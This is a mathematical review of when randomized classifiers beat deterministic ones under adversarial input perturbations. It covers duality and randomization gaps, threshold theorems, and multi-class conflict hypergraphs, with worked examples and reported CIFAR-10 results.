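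Suppose half the data is at −ε with the label −, and the other half is spread evenly from ε to 1 + ε with the label +. The defender's classifiers again give x the score x − t, with t between 0 and 1. The attacker moves the − inputs to 0 and shifts every + input left by ε, so the + inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1. A classifier with t above 0 gets all the − inputs right and a share t of the + inputs wrong, so its worst-case risk is t/2. At t = 0, the − inputs land on the boundary and count as errors, so the risk jumps to 1/2. The value of the game is 0, but no mixture attains it, because any probability on t = 0 causes errors on the − inputs and any probability on t above 0 causes errors on the + inputs. The defender can still get close to 0, since t = 0.01 has a worst-case risk of only 0.005.

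Meunier and colleagues write that their theorem suggests randomizing could substantially improve robustness. A zero gap means that the best mixtures approach the value of the game. It does not by itself imply that randomizing helps, because a deterministic classifier may already attain that value. Meunier and colleagues also show that a deterministic defender faces no gap if the set of parameters is convex and the loss is a convex function of the parameters. However, they cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss when there is an attacker.

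### The duality gap equals the randomization gap

The randomization gap is the lowest worst-case risk among deterministic classifiers minus the lowest among mixtures. It is also the duality gap of the game with a deterministic defender.

Against an attack a that is fixed in advance, at least one classifier in a mixture does as well as the mixture. A defender who moves second therefore gains nothing from randomizing:

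inf over q of r(q, a) = inf over h of r(h, a).

The sup-inf is then the same whether or not the defender randomizes. By the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, it also equals the lowest worst-case risk of mixtures. The duality gap of the deterministic game is the lowest worst-case risk of deterministic classifiers minus the sup-inf. The randomization gap is that same risk minus the lowest worst-case risk of mixtures, so the two gaps are equal.

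The last step requires the duality gap to vanish when both players randomize, but in the Sion–Wolfe game it does not. A minimizer who moves first and picks a single number can always be made to lose 1. A minimizer who randomizes can hold the loss to 3/7, and the maximizer can secure 1/3. Letting the minimizer randomize therefore shrinks the gap from 2/3 to 2/21.

In the classification game, the equality means that a result about one gap also applies to the other. Pydi and Jog's result that the duality gap is zero for two labels, for example, means that mixtures cannot help in that case. When the defender of the three-location data set has only two classifiers, both gaps are 1/4. The equality also gives a way to bound the gain from randomizing without searching through mixtures. For any fixed attack, the risk of every mixture is at least the lowest error that a single classifier can achieve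 against that attack. If a deterministic classifier has a worst-case risk of 0.40 and some attack forces an error of at least 0.38 on every classifier in the family, no mixture can improve on that classifier by more than 0.02.

### An equilibrium that depends on a flat boundary

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found an equilibrium between two methods that people use in practice. In their game, the attacker and the defender simultaneously add vectors, each of length at most ε, to the input of a fixed two-label classifier. The attacker's vector may depend on the input, but the defender must use the same vector, or draw from the same distribution of vectors, for every input. The attacker wins if the label changes.

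Pal and Vidal assume that the classifier's boundary is flat near each input. The attacker's best move is then a step of length ε straight towards the boundary, whatever the defender does. This is the fast gradient method, which takes its direction from the gradient of the classifier's score. The defender's best response is a shift that leaves as many inputs as possible on the correct side and at least ε from the boundary. If several shifts are equally good, the defender may draw one at random. Pal and Vidal call this randomized smoothing. The term usually means adding noise that is equally likely to point in any direction and does not depend on the classifier.

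The defender doesn't need to randomize here. Pal and Vidal point out that always using one of the best shifts works equally well, so the game also has a pure equilibrium. A shift amounts to moving the whole decision boundary, so when the boundary is flat, it protects inputs on one side by exposing those on the other.

In the proof, a single gradient step is the best attack because the boundary is flat. Pal and Vidal tested this on a small network that distinguishes the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They compared the single step with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which recalculates the gradient at each step. The table gives the percent accuracy of the network and of a version with a flat boundary around each input.

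| Attack | Defence | Network | Flat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | none | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Single step | shift | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Ten steps | none | 47.7 | 85.6 |
| Ten steps | shift | 75.1 | 99.1 |

The single step is the stronger attack on the flat version, as the theorem predicts. But the ten-step attack is stronger on the network itself, with and without the defence, so the single step is not a best response and the two strategies are not in equilibrium. The defended network's robustness may be lower than even 75.1%, because Pal and Vidal computed the ten-step attack without accounting for the defender's shift.

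They defend the assumption with plots of a CIFAR-10 network in which the boundary looks roughly straight near many images, but these plots show only two-dimensional slices of a space with thousands of dimensions. They also argue that the boundary of a network built from linear pieces bends only where pieces meet, and that these places have zero volume. But the theorem requires inputs to be at least 2ε from every bend, and the region within 2ε of the bends has positive volume.

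## When the defender has only a limited family of classifiers

Pydi and Jog proved that with two labels and a hard-budget attacker, no mixture beats the best deterministic classifier if the defender can choose any measurable region. In the three-location example of Meunier and colleagues, the defender has only two classifiers, and flipping a coin between them lowers the worst-case risk from 1 to 3/4 against a hard-budget attacker. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain that both results hold because they assume different families of classifiers. Defenders in practice also have a limited family, such as linear classifiers or networks with a fixed number of layers.

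Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also count Pinot and colleagues' mixtures among the conflicting findings, but a limited family of classifiers does not explain that finding. Those mixtures work by deterring a penalized attacker, and can do so even when the defender may use any continuous score.

### The matching-penny gap

Suppose a mixture draws each of its members with a fixed probability, which is the member's weight. A member is vulnerable at an input if the attacker can move the input, within the budget, to a point that the member mislabels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define the matching-penny gap at an input as

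gap = (total weight of the vulnerable members) − (largest total weight of members that a single move can fool).

If the attacker can fool either of two equally weighted classifiers but no single move fools both, the attacker has to guess which one the defender will draw, as in matching pennies. The vulnerable classifiers have a total weight of 1, but a single move can fool only 1/2, so the gap between the two is 1/2. If some move fools both classifiers, the gap is 0.

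The theorem is that

worst-case risk of the mixture = average worst-case risk of its members − expected gap,

where the average uses the members' weights and the expectation is over the data.

The proof starts from a member's worst-case risk, which is the share of the data at which it is vulnerable. The members' average risk is therefore the expected total weight of the vulnerable members. When the attacker moves an input to x′, the mixture errs with probability equal to the total weight of the members that mislabel x′. The attacker chooses x′ to maximize this weight, so the mixture's risk is the expected maximum weight of the members that a single move can fool. The difference between the two risks is the expected gap.

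The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never less robust than its members are on average. It beats every classifier in the family exactly when

expected gap > average risk of its members − lowest risk in the family.

Two equally robust classifiers meet this condition if they have any gap, provided no other classifier in the family is more robust. A larger difference in robustness requires a larger gap. If two classifiers have risks of 0.40 and 0.44, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average risk of 0.42, which is 0.02 above the lower risk, so the expected gap must be more than 0.02. The gap is 1/2 at points where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once, so these points must make up more than 4% of the data.

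With two classifiers, an uneven coin is never better than both a fair coin and the more robust classifier alone. Let their risks be R₁ ≤ R₂, let m be the share of the data where the attacker can fool either but not both, and let the defender use the second classifier with probability t ≤ 1/2. The gap at those inputs is t, so the mixture has a risk of

R₁ + t(R₂ − R₁ − m).

If m is greater than R₂ − R₁, the risk falls as t rises to 1/2, and raising t further never helps. Otherwise, t = 0 is optimal. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved this rule in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. It resembles the rule that Vorobeychik and Li found for an attacker who tries to reconstruct the defender's classifier.

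### Three examples

In the example of Meunier and colleagues, one classifier answers + only on the left and the other only on the right. The attacker can fool both at once on the outer points, which are labelled +, by moving them to 0, so the gap for those points is zero. The attacker must move the points at 0 left to fool one classifier and right to fool the other, so choosing the classifier by a fair coin gives these points a gap of 1/2. They make up half the data, so the expected gap is 1/4 and the risk falls from 1 to 3/4.

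In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the defender can use any linear classifier in the plane. Half the data is at (0, 1) and labeled +. The other half is labeled − and split evenly between (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The attacker's budget is 1. A linear classifier that protects the + data can protect only one of the three − points, so its risk is at least 1/3. One that does not protect the + data has a risk of at least 1/2.

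Two mirror-image classifiers each achieve a risk of 1/3 by protecting the + data and one of the upper − points. Both are vulnerable at (0, −2), but the attacker has to move that point up and to the right to fool one, and up and to the left to fool the other. With a fair coin, this point, which holds a sixth of the data, therefore has a gap of 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/12 and the mixture has a risk of 1/4. A biased coin also achieves a risk below 1/3, as long as it sometimes selects each classifier.

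In their most extreme example, all the data lie at the centre of a circle of radius ε and have the label +. The family consists of all linear classifiers whose boundary touches the circle at a single point and that assign the label − on the boundary and beyond it. The attacker can fool any one of them by moving the data to the point where its boundary touches the circle, so each has a risk of 1. But each classifier has a different point of contact, so no move fools two of them. A mixture of n classifiers with equal weights therefore has a risk of 1/n, and a mixture spread evenly over all directions has a risk of 0.

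The gap can also be zero everywhere, however many classifiers the defender mixes. With two labels, this happens if the classifiers' + regions are nested, meaning that for any two regions, one contains the other. A move that pushes a − input into the smaller region also puts it in the larger one, and a move that pushes a + input out of the larger region also takes it out of the smaller one. For example, a defender gains nothing by randomizing the position of a single boundary on a line if + is always on its right.

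### The threshold theorem

For two labels and a hard-budget attacker, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues replace a randomized classifier with a deterministic one by applying a threshold to g(x), the probability that the randomized classifier predicts + at x. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier predicts + where g(x) is greater than α and − everywhere else. They prove that at least one threshold classifier has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the randomized classifier.

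The proof shows that the risk of the randomized classifier is the average risk of its threshold classifiers, with α spread evenly from 0 to 1. Take a − input, and let s be the supremum of g over the points where the attacker can move it. The attacker can make the randomized classifier err with a probability of s, or arbitrarily close to it. A threshold classifier is vulnerable at this input exactly when α is less than s, which is true of a share s of the thresholds. For a + input, let i be the infimum of g within the attacker's reach. The randomized classifier errs with a probability of up to 1 − i, and the vulnerable thresholds are those above i, again a share of 1 − i. Averaging over the data gives

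R(g) = average of R(threshold classifier) over all α from 0 to 1.

The threshold classifiers cannot all have a risk above their own average, so at least one is as robust as the randomized classifier.

The matching-penny gap gives another way to understand the theorem. If we draw α at random and use the classifier with that threshold, we output + with probability g(x), as the original classifier does. Every randomized classifier with two labels is therefore equivalent to a mixture of nested regions, and such a mixture has no gap.

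The argument uses a single number to describe the classifier's behaviour at each point, and the theorem fails with three or more labels. It also fails against an attacker who is penalized for moving points. Suppose a move raises the randomized classifier's probability of error from 0 to 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The randomized classifier deters this move, but a threshold classifier with α below 0.05 does not, because the move raises its probability of error from 0 to 1.

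A fair mixture of two classifiers has only two threshold classifiers. If the threshold α is below 1/2, the defender answers + whenever either member does. If α is 1/2 or more, the defender answers + only when both members do. The table gives the worst-case risks for two of the examples.

| Example | Each member | Fair mixture | + if either answers + | + only if both answer + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
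| Three locations on a line | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four points in the plane | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the three-location example, the two members never both answer +, so the stricter rule always answers −. This constant classifier is outside the original pair and has the lowest risk of any classifier there. In the plane, the stricter rule answers + only in the wedge where the two half-planes overlap. It makes no errors, even under attack, but it is not a linear classifier. In both rows, the mixture's risk is the average of the last two columns. The mixture beats its members, but the worse of the two rules raises its risk.

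The best threshold depends on the data. If we swap the two labels everywhere in the three-location example, including in the classifiers' answers, the rule that answers + only when both classifiers do has a risk of 1. The defender should instead answer + when either classifier does, which again gives a constant classifier with a risk of 1/2.

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) gave an earlier, related result for optimal classifiers. It replaces the deterministic classifier with a function g that takes values from 0 to 1, and shows that cutting an optimal g at a threshold gives an optimal deterministic classifier. The attacker in this game may move inputs by any distance strictly less than ε. The result follows from the averaging argument, because if the average risk of the threshold classifiers is the lowest possible,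 almost all of them must attain it. A defender can therefore optimize over randomized classifiers, where the worst-case risk is a convex function of the probabilities g(x), and then threshold the solution. Optimizing directly over deterministic classifiers is not a convex problem, because they do not form a convex set.

### Weighted votes and added noise

For a mixture of M classifiers, g(x) is the total weight of the members that output + at x. Each threshold classifier is therefore a weighted vote that outputs + if this total exceeds α. The possible totals are the sums of subsets of the weights, so there are at most 2ᴹ different votes to consider. If the weights are equal, only the number of members that output + matters, so there are only M different votes. With three equally weighted members, for example, the defender can require at least one, two or three of them to output +.

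For every mixture of finitely many two-label classifiers, some weighted vote of the same members is at least as robust. This result applies to votes, but many deterministic ensembles instead average their members' numerical scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that such an average can be less robust than every one of its members.

Other defences add random noise to the input and then apply a fixed classifier. Here g(x) is the probability that the fixed classifier outputs + on the noisy input, and a threshold classifier compares this probability with α. With α = 1/2, this is the standard form of randomized smoothing, which returns the noisy classifier's most likely label. Randomized smoothing is deterministic if one can compute the probability exactly. The theorem guarantees that, for some α, the threshold classifier is at least as robust as drawing the noise once and using the result, but this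 α may have to differ from 1/2. The same argument applies to defences that add noise to a network's weights.

### Families that gain nothing from mixing

If the family already contains the threshold classifiers of its mixtures, randomizing cannot lower the defender's worst-case risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this holds for mixtures of finitely many classifiers if the family is closed under union and intersection. A family is closed in this sense if, whenever two of its classifiers predict + exactly on regions A and B, it also contains a classifier that predicts + exactly on A ∪ B and one that does so exactly on A ∩ B.

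The reason is that unions and intersections are enough to build any weighted vote. Take every group of members whose total weight exceeds α. The intersection of a group's + regions is where the whole group answers +, and the union of these intersections is where the vote answers +. With three members of equal weight and a majority rule, this gives

(A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C).

The family of all measurable regions is closed in this sense, so the result agrees with that of Pydi and Jog. It shows only that mixtures cannot go below the infimum for deterministic classifiers, not that an optimal classifier exists. Nested families are closed, and so is the family of finite unions of intervals on a line. The family of linear classifiers in the plane is not closed, because the overlap of two half-planes is usually a wedge or a strip. Mixing can also fail to help when the family is not closed. If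 we add the constant classifier − to the pair in the three-location example, the family still lacks the union of the two original + regions, but mixing does not help because the constant classifier already has the lowest possible risk.

The two theorems together give an exact formula for combining two classifiers. The risk of their fair mixture is the average risk of the members minus the expected gap, and also the average risk of the union and intersection rules. If m is again the share of the data where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both, then

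R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) = R(A) + R(B) − m.

In the plane example, the left side is 1/2 + 0 and the right side is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6. The 2-alternating inequality implies that the left side is never larger than R(A) + R(B), and the formula shows that the difference is exactly m. If A and B both have the lowest risk of all measurable regions, m must be zero, because otherwise their union or their intersection would have a lower risk. Two optimally robust classifiers can therefore disagree, but they cannot complement each other in the way that makes mixing useful.

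### The cost of the deterministic replacement

A mixture runs one of its M classifiers on each input, while a deterministic vote runs all M and so takes M times as much computation. Both must store all M classifiers. For ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag count 4.4 billion operations per image when all four run and 1.1 billion when the defender draws one. A defender who can run only one network per input may therefore prefer the mixture, even though some vote is at least as robust.

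The defender still has to find a good threshold, because the theorem only guarantees that one exists. Ten members with unequal weights can produce up to 1,024 different totals, and with neural networks the defender can only estimate the vote's worst-case risk at each threshold by attacking it. If the attack misses some errors, the wrong threshold could look best.

The replacement may also be more complicated than any of the original classifiers, like the wedge in the plane example. But it can be simpler, like the constant classifier in the three-location and circle examples. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much complexity the replacement adds in general.

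Bungert and colleagues show that when the defender may use any region and the attacker's budget is measured in straight-line distance, some optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. This means that the boundary has a tangent at every point, and the tangent's direction changes continuously. The result holds for any data distribution, even if the best classifier without an attacker has a very irregular boundary. They suggest that this smoothness should help networks approximate the optimum, since known results relate the required network size to the smoothness of the region. They do not calculate how large a network a real image data set would need.

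An attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attack on a vote, but repeating one on a mixture may succeed because the mixture may draw a different classifier the next time.

### Fixing the random draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler way to remove the randomness. The defender makes t random draws before using the classifier. For every input, the defender runs the classifier with each of the same t draws and returns the majority answer. The attacker may know the draws.

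Suppose that wherever the attacker moves a certain input, the randomized classifier errs with a probability of less than 1/2 − η, for some margin η. At each of those places, the chance that most of the t draws are wrong falls exponentially as t grows. If the attacker has a finite number N of possible moves, a large enough t makes it unlikely that the majority is wrong after any of them. Ahmadi and colleagues use

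t = (100/η²) · log(N/δ)

draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case risk of the majority vote is then at most δ plus the share of the data where the attacker can make the randomized classifier err with a probability of at least 1/2 − η.

That share can be much larger than the risk of the randomized classifier. If the risk is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the theorem only guarantees a share of at most 2 × 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The share can also be smaller than the risk, and it is 0 if the randomized classifier's error probability under attack is 0.2 on every input.

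The three-location example shows how the method can fail. If the defender fixes an odd number of draws from the fair mixture, one of the two classifiers is drawn more often, and the majority vote always gives that classifier's answer. The vote therefore has a worst-case risk of 1, compared with 3/4 for the mixture and 1/2 for the constant classifier that thresholding finds. Fixed draws approximate the threshold classifier with α = 1/2, which may not be the best threshold, and in this example g(x) is exactly 1/2 on both sides. However, the method works with any number of labels, because the right label always wins if more than half the draws are correct.

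The number of draws in the theorem is far too large for images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker with a budget of 8 steps in either direction can set each to as many as 17 values. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million draws.

Ahmadi and colleagues used only 11 networks in their experiment. They started from a defence by Dong and Xu in which a ResNet-18 network has random, untrained filters in its first layer and draws new ones for every input. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained each network with its own fixed random filters and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

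| Attack | 11 fixed networks | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.03 | 85.80 |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 66.00 | 64.52 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 63.02 | 62.49 |
| AutoAttack | 66.96 | 65.91 |

The fixed networks did slightly better in every row, so removing the fresh randomness did not reduce the measured robustness. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because it covers repeated draws from one trained classifier, and these networks were trained separately, each around its own filter. The measured accuracies are probably too high, because AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and should leave less accuracy than 20 steps of gradient descent, but here it leaves more. This suggests that the attacks were not well adapted to either vote, so a better attack might also change which looks more robust.

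## Three or more labels: cases where every deterministic classifier falls short

With two labels and a hard-budget attacker, the threshold theorem shows how to convert any randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is at least as robust. With three labels, this is not always possible. García Trillos and colleagues found a small example in which a classifier that flips a coin is more robust than every deterministic one. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) independently found the same example in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

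### Three points in a triangle

Three equally likely points, labelled A, B and C, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The attacker can move each point anywhere in a disc of radius ε around it. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and their discs overlap or touch, because the attacker can then move both to the same place. Every pair is in conflict once ε reaches 0.5, but all three discs have a point in common only when ε is at least 1/√3 (about 0.577), the distance from a corner to the centre.

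Suppose ε lies between these two values. A deterministic classifier protects a point if it gives the right label everywhere in the point's disc. It cannot protect two points in conflict, because it gives each place in the overlap a single label. It therefore protects at most one of the three points, so its worst-case risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that always outputs A has a worst-case risk of exactly 2/3.

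A randomized classifier can flip a fair coin between the two labels wherever two discs overlap, and give the point's own label in the rest of each disc. The classifier is then right with probability at least 1/2 wherever the attacker moves a point, so its worst-case risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can split the data at each point equally between the midpoints of the two adjoining sides. Each midpoint then holds equal amounts of two labels, so any classifier gets half of the data there wrong.

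| Budget ε | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomized risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The coin helps because of the matching-penny gap. Let h₁ answer A where the discs of A and B overlap, B where those of B and C overlap, and C where those of C and A overlap. Let h₂ give the other label in each overlap. The attacker can fool either classifier at every point, so each has a worst-case risk of 1, which is worse than always answering A. But no single move fools both. The attacker has to move A towards C to fool h₁ and towards B to fool h₂, and the same holds for the other two points. A fair mixture of h₁ and h₂ therefore has a gap of 1/2 at every point and a risk of 1/2.

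García Trillos and colleagues also argue that no deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium here. In their proof, the defender relabels the places where the attacker has put misclassified points, and then makes no errors. The proof doesn't cover attacks that put points with different labels in the same place, where some errors are unavoidable. The conclusion is still correct, because the classifier in a pure equilibrium would need a worst-case risk of 1/2, and every deterministic classifier has a worst-case risk of at least 2/3.

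### From conflicts to packings

Dai and colleagues analyse any finite data set by building its conflict hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph in which a single edge, called a "hyperedge", can join any number of points instead of just two. In the conflict hypergraph, a set of points forms a hyperedge if they all have different labels and their ε-balls have a point in common. The conflict graph records only the pairs. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) had used a conflict graph for two labels.

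For a given classifier, let qᵢ be the lowest probability of a correct answer that the attacker can force at point i. The attacker can bring all the points of a hyperedge e to one place, where the classifier's probabilities for their labels add up to at most 1. Therefore

sum of qᵢ over the points in e ≤ 1, for every hyperedge e.

The defender can achieve any non-negative values qᵢ that satisfy these constraints. At each place x, the defender considers the points that the attacker can move to x and gives each label a probability equal to the largest qᵢ among the points with that label. The points with these largest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the defender can give any remainder to any label. The highest accuracy under attack is therefore the optimal value of a linear program that maximizes the sum of pᵢqᵢ subject to the constraints, where pᵢ is the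 share of the data at point i.

For a deterministic classifier, each qᵢ is either 0 or 1. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, point out that the defender then faces a set-packing problem, which is to choose points with the largest possible total share such that no hyperedge contains two of them. A randomized defender faces the fractional version, in which a point can be partly chosen. This gives

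randomization gap = (value of the best fractional packing) − (value of the best packing).

A finite data set has only finitely many packings, so at least one is best, and an optimal deterministic classifier always exists. The triangle example shows that a randomized classifier may still be more robust than it.

The best packing depends only on which pairs of points conflict, since any two points in a hyperedge already do. So the lowest deterministic risk in the triangle stays at 2/3 when the three discs start to meet, while the lowest randomized risk rises. With three or more labels, finding the best packing is NP-hard, but the fractional problem is a linear program, so the best randomized classifier is often easier to compute than the best deterministic one.

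### A ring of five points

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with five equally likely points in a ring, where each point conflicts only with its two neighbours. The corners of a regular pentagon with side length 1 form such a ring for ε from 0.5 to just under 0.809. A deterministic classifier can protect two points that are not neighbours, but any third point would conflict with one of them, so the lowest deterministic risk is 3/5.

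A randomized classifier can again set every qᵢ to 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. This is optimal because each of the five neighbouring pairs has a total of at most 1, and every point belongs to two pairs. Adding the five constraints gives

2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅) ≤ 5,

so the average of the qᵢ is at most 1/2. The randomization gap is 1/10.

In the paper's example, all five points have different labels, but three labels are enough if they are arranged A, B, A, B, C around the ring. Two labels are not enough, because two neighbours on an odd ring would have to share a label and so would not conflict. On an odd ring of n points, a deterministic classifier can protect (n − 1)/2 of them, so the gap is 1/(2n), which shrinks as the ring gets longer. Even rings have no gap, since the defender can protect every other point.

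### Why two labels leave no gap

With two labels, every conflict is between a + point and a − point, so the graph of conflicts is bipartite, meaning its vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups. The fractional packing problem on a bipartite graph always has a whole-number optimum.

The averaging argument behind the threshold theorem also proves this. Take any fractional packing and draw a threshold α uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The defender protects each + point whose qᵢ is greater than α and each − point whose qᵢ is greater than 1 − α. A protected + point and a protected − point can't be in conflict, because their values add up to more than 1 and the values of conflicting points in a packing add up to at most 1. Each point is protected with probability qᵢ, so the defender does as well on average as the fractional packing, and some α must do at least that well.

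With a third label, the defender would need a third threshold whose sum with each of α and 1 − α is at least 1. That threshold would have to be at least 1/2, and higher unless α = 1/2, so a point with the third label and a qᵢ of 1/2 would almost never be protected.

### Three structures that can cause a gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomizing can help only if the conflicts contain at least one of three structures:

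- A missing clique is a set of points that all conflict with one another but whose ε-balls have no point in common, as in the triangle.
- An odd hole is a ring of five or more points, odd in number, in which each point conflicts only with its two neighbours.
- An odd anti-hole is the reverse of an odd hole, so each point conflicts with every point in the ring except its two neighbours.

The proof compares the fractional problem with a stricter one, in which the qᵢ of any set of mutually conflicting points must add up to at most 1, even if their balls have no common point. The randomization gap is the accuracy lost by adding these constraints, plus the accuracy lost by then requiring every qᵢ to be 0 or 1. The first loss is zero if there is no missing clique. The second is zero if the conflict graph is "perfect", which by a well-known theorem means that it has no odd hole or odd anti-hole.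 In the triangle, the stricter constraints lower the accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3, and requiring whole numbers doesn't lower it further. In the ring of five, the stricter constraints leave the accuracy at 1/2, and requiring whole numbers lowers it to 2/5.

An anti-hole of five points is also a ring of five, so the smallest new case has seven points. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct one in seven dimensions under the ℓ∞ distance. If the seven points are equally likely, a deterministic classifier can protect only two of them, while a randomized one can set every qᵢ to 1/3. Their risks are 5/7 and 2/3, respectively, a gap of 1/21. This example needs at least four labels, because only neighbours in the ring can share a label.

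The structures are necessary for a gap but not sufficient, because the gap also depends on how much of the data lies at each point. In the triangle, the best deterministic accuracy is the share of the most common label, and the best randomized accuracy is that share or 1/2, whichever is larger. (Dai and colleagues give the formula for randomized accuracy but call it a loss.) If A, B and C have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the lowest risk is 0.6 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a randomized one. The attacker sends 0.2 of the data from each of A and B to the midpoint between them, 0.2 from each of A and C to theirs, and 0.1 from each of B and C to theirs. If A makes up at least half of the data, B and C together make up no more of it than A does, and always answering A is optimal even among randomized classifiers.

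For any arrangement with one of the structures, some choice of shares produces a gap. Checking for the structures takes polynomial time, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. They conjecture that the same is true of checking any condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a gap.

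### Under the maximum norm, a missing clique cannot occur

Under the ℓ∞ distance, which RobustBench uses, the ε-ball around a point x is a box that covers the interval from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε in each coordinate j. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every coordinate.

Suppose every two boxes in a collection overlap. Each box spans an interval in each coordinate, and no interval starts after another in the same coordinate ends. The latest start is therefore no later than the earliest end, and any number between the two lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a number in every coordinate gives a point that lies in all the boxes. So if every two points in a set conflict, the whole set forms a hyperedge.

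The triangle example therefore has no counterpart under ℓ∞, but the ring does. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1) form a ring of five for ε from 0.5 to just under 0.75. The best deterministic classifier again has risk 3/5, and the best randomized classifier has risk 1/2.

### How large the gap can be

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues generalize the triangle to K equally likely points with different labels, all equally far apart. Four such points form a regular tetrahedron, and larger sets need more dimensions. With a budget of half the distance between points, every pair conflicts, but no three of their balls meet. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a randomized one can set every qᵢ to 1/2. The gap between their risks is therefore 1/2 − 1/K. With ten labels, the deterministic risk is 0.9 and the randomized risk is 0.5.

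No finite data set with K labels can have a larger gap. Dropping all the constraints except those on pairs can only help the randomized defender. By a standard result about packing problems on graphs, some optimal solution then uses only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Let s be the total share of the points with value 1/2. None of these points conflicts with a point of value 1, because the two values would add up to more than 1. A deterministic defender can therefore protect every point of value 1, plus the points of value 1/2 that have the most common label in that group. Those extra points have a total share of at least s/K, so the gap is at most s/2 − s/K, which is no more than 1/2 − 1/K.

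For two labels, this bound is zero, as it should be. For three labels, it is 1/6, so the triangle is the worst case.

The example of equidistant points relies on a missing clique and has only one point per label. To get large gaps without either feature, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use a 1993 procedure by Chung, Cleve and Dagum. Each round makes six copies of a graph and connects them without creating any triangles. This multiplies the number of points by six, but the size of the largest set without conflicts by at most four. Starting from the ring of five, one round gives 30 points, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 8. After five rounds, it can protect at most 2,048 of 38,880 points, or about 5%. A randomized classifier can still protect each point with probability 1/2, because no three points are in mutual conflict.

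Any graph can be the conflict graph of some data set if the inputs have enough dimensions, so these gaps can occur in the classification game, including under ℓ∞. The number of labels grows no faster than about √(n/log n) for n points. However, the construction uses more dimensions as the graph grows, and there is no evidence that natural data would look like this.

### Continuous data and many labels

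For two labels, the lowest worst-case risk depends on how much of the data can be paired up within 2ε. García Trillos and colleagues use multimarginal optimal transport, which matches several distributions at once, to generalize this to any number of labels and any distribution. The attacker sorts the data into groups of differently labeled inputs that can all move to the same point. A group of mass m contains an amount m of each of its labels, and the defender can get only one of them right, so the best randomized accuracy is the smallest total mass of groups that covers all the data. In the triangle, three pairs of mass 1/6 cover everything, which gives an accuracy of 1/2. Once all three discs meet, one group of mass 1/3 is enough, and the accuracy falls to 1/3.

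García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim prove in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) that an optimal randomized classifier and an optimal attack exist for any number of labels in Euclidean space, and that they form an equilibrium. Their earlier construction guaranteed a measurable classifier only for finite data or a continuous movement penalty. A hard budget acts as a penalty that jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε, so they approximate it with continuous penalties and show that the resulting classifiers have a measurable limit.

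The existence theorem does not cover deterministic classifiers. The defender can always get an optimal deterministic classifier when there is no attacker, by giving each input its most likely label. But if there is an attacker and there are three or more labels, there is no general way to turn an optimal randomized classifier into an equally robust deterministic one.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues study only finite data and leave other distributions open, but a gap can also occur in continuous data. Suppose each label in the triangle is spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.01 around its corner, and ε is 0.53. Any two inputs with different labels are at most 1.02 apart, so they conflict, but no point is within ε of inputs from all three labels. The lowest possible risk is still 2/3 for a deterministic classifier and 1/2 for a randomized one.

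### Evidence from image data

Dai and colleagues computed bounds on the lowest possible risk for the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 attacker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 to 10.9 across classes, and the lowest risk is 0 at budgets of 1 and 2. A randomized classifier with zero risk must set every qᵢ to 1, so a deterministic classifier can do equally well. Dai and colleagues did not search for the three structures, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran no experiments.

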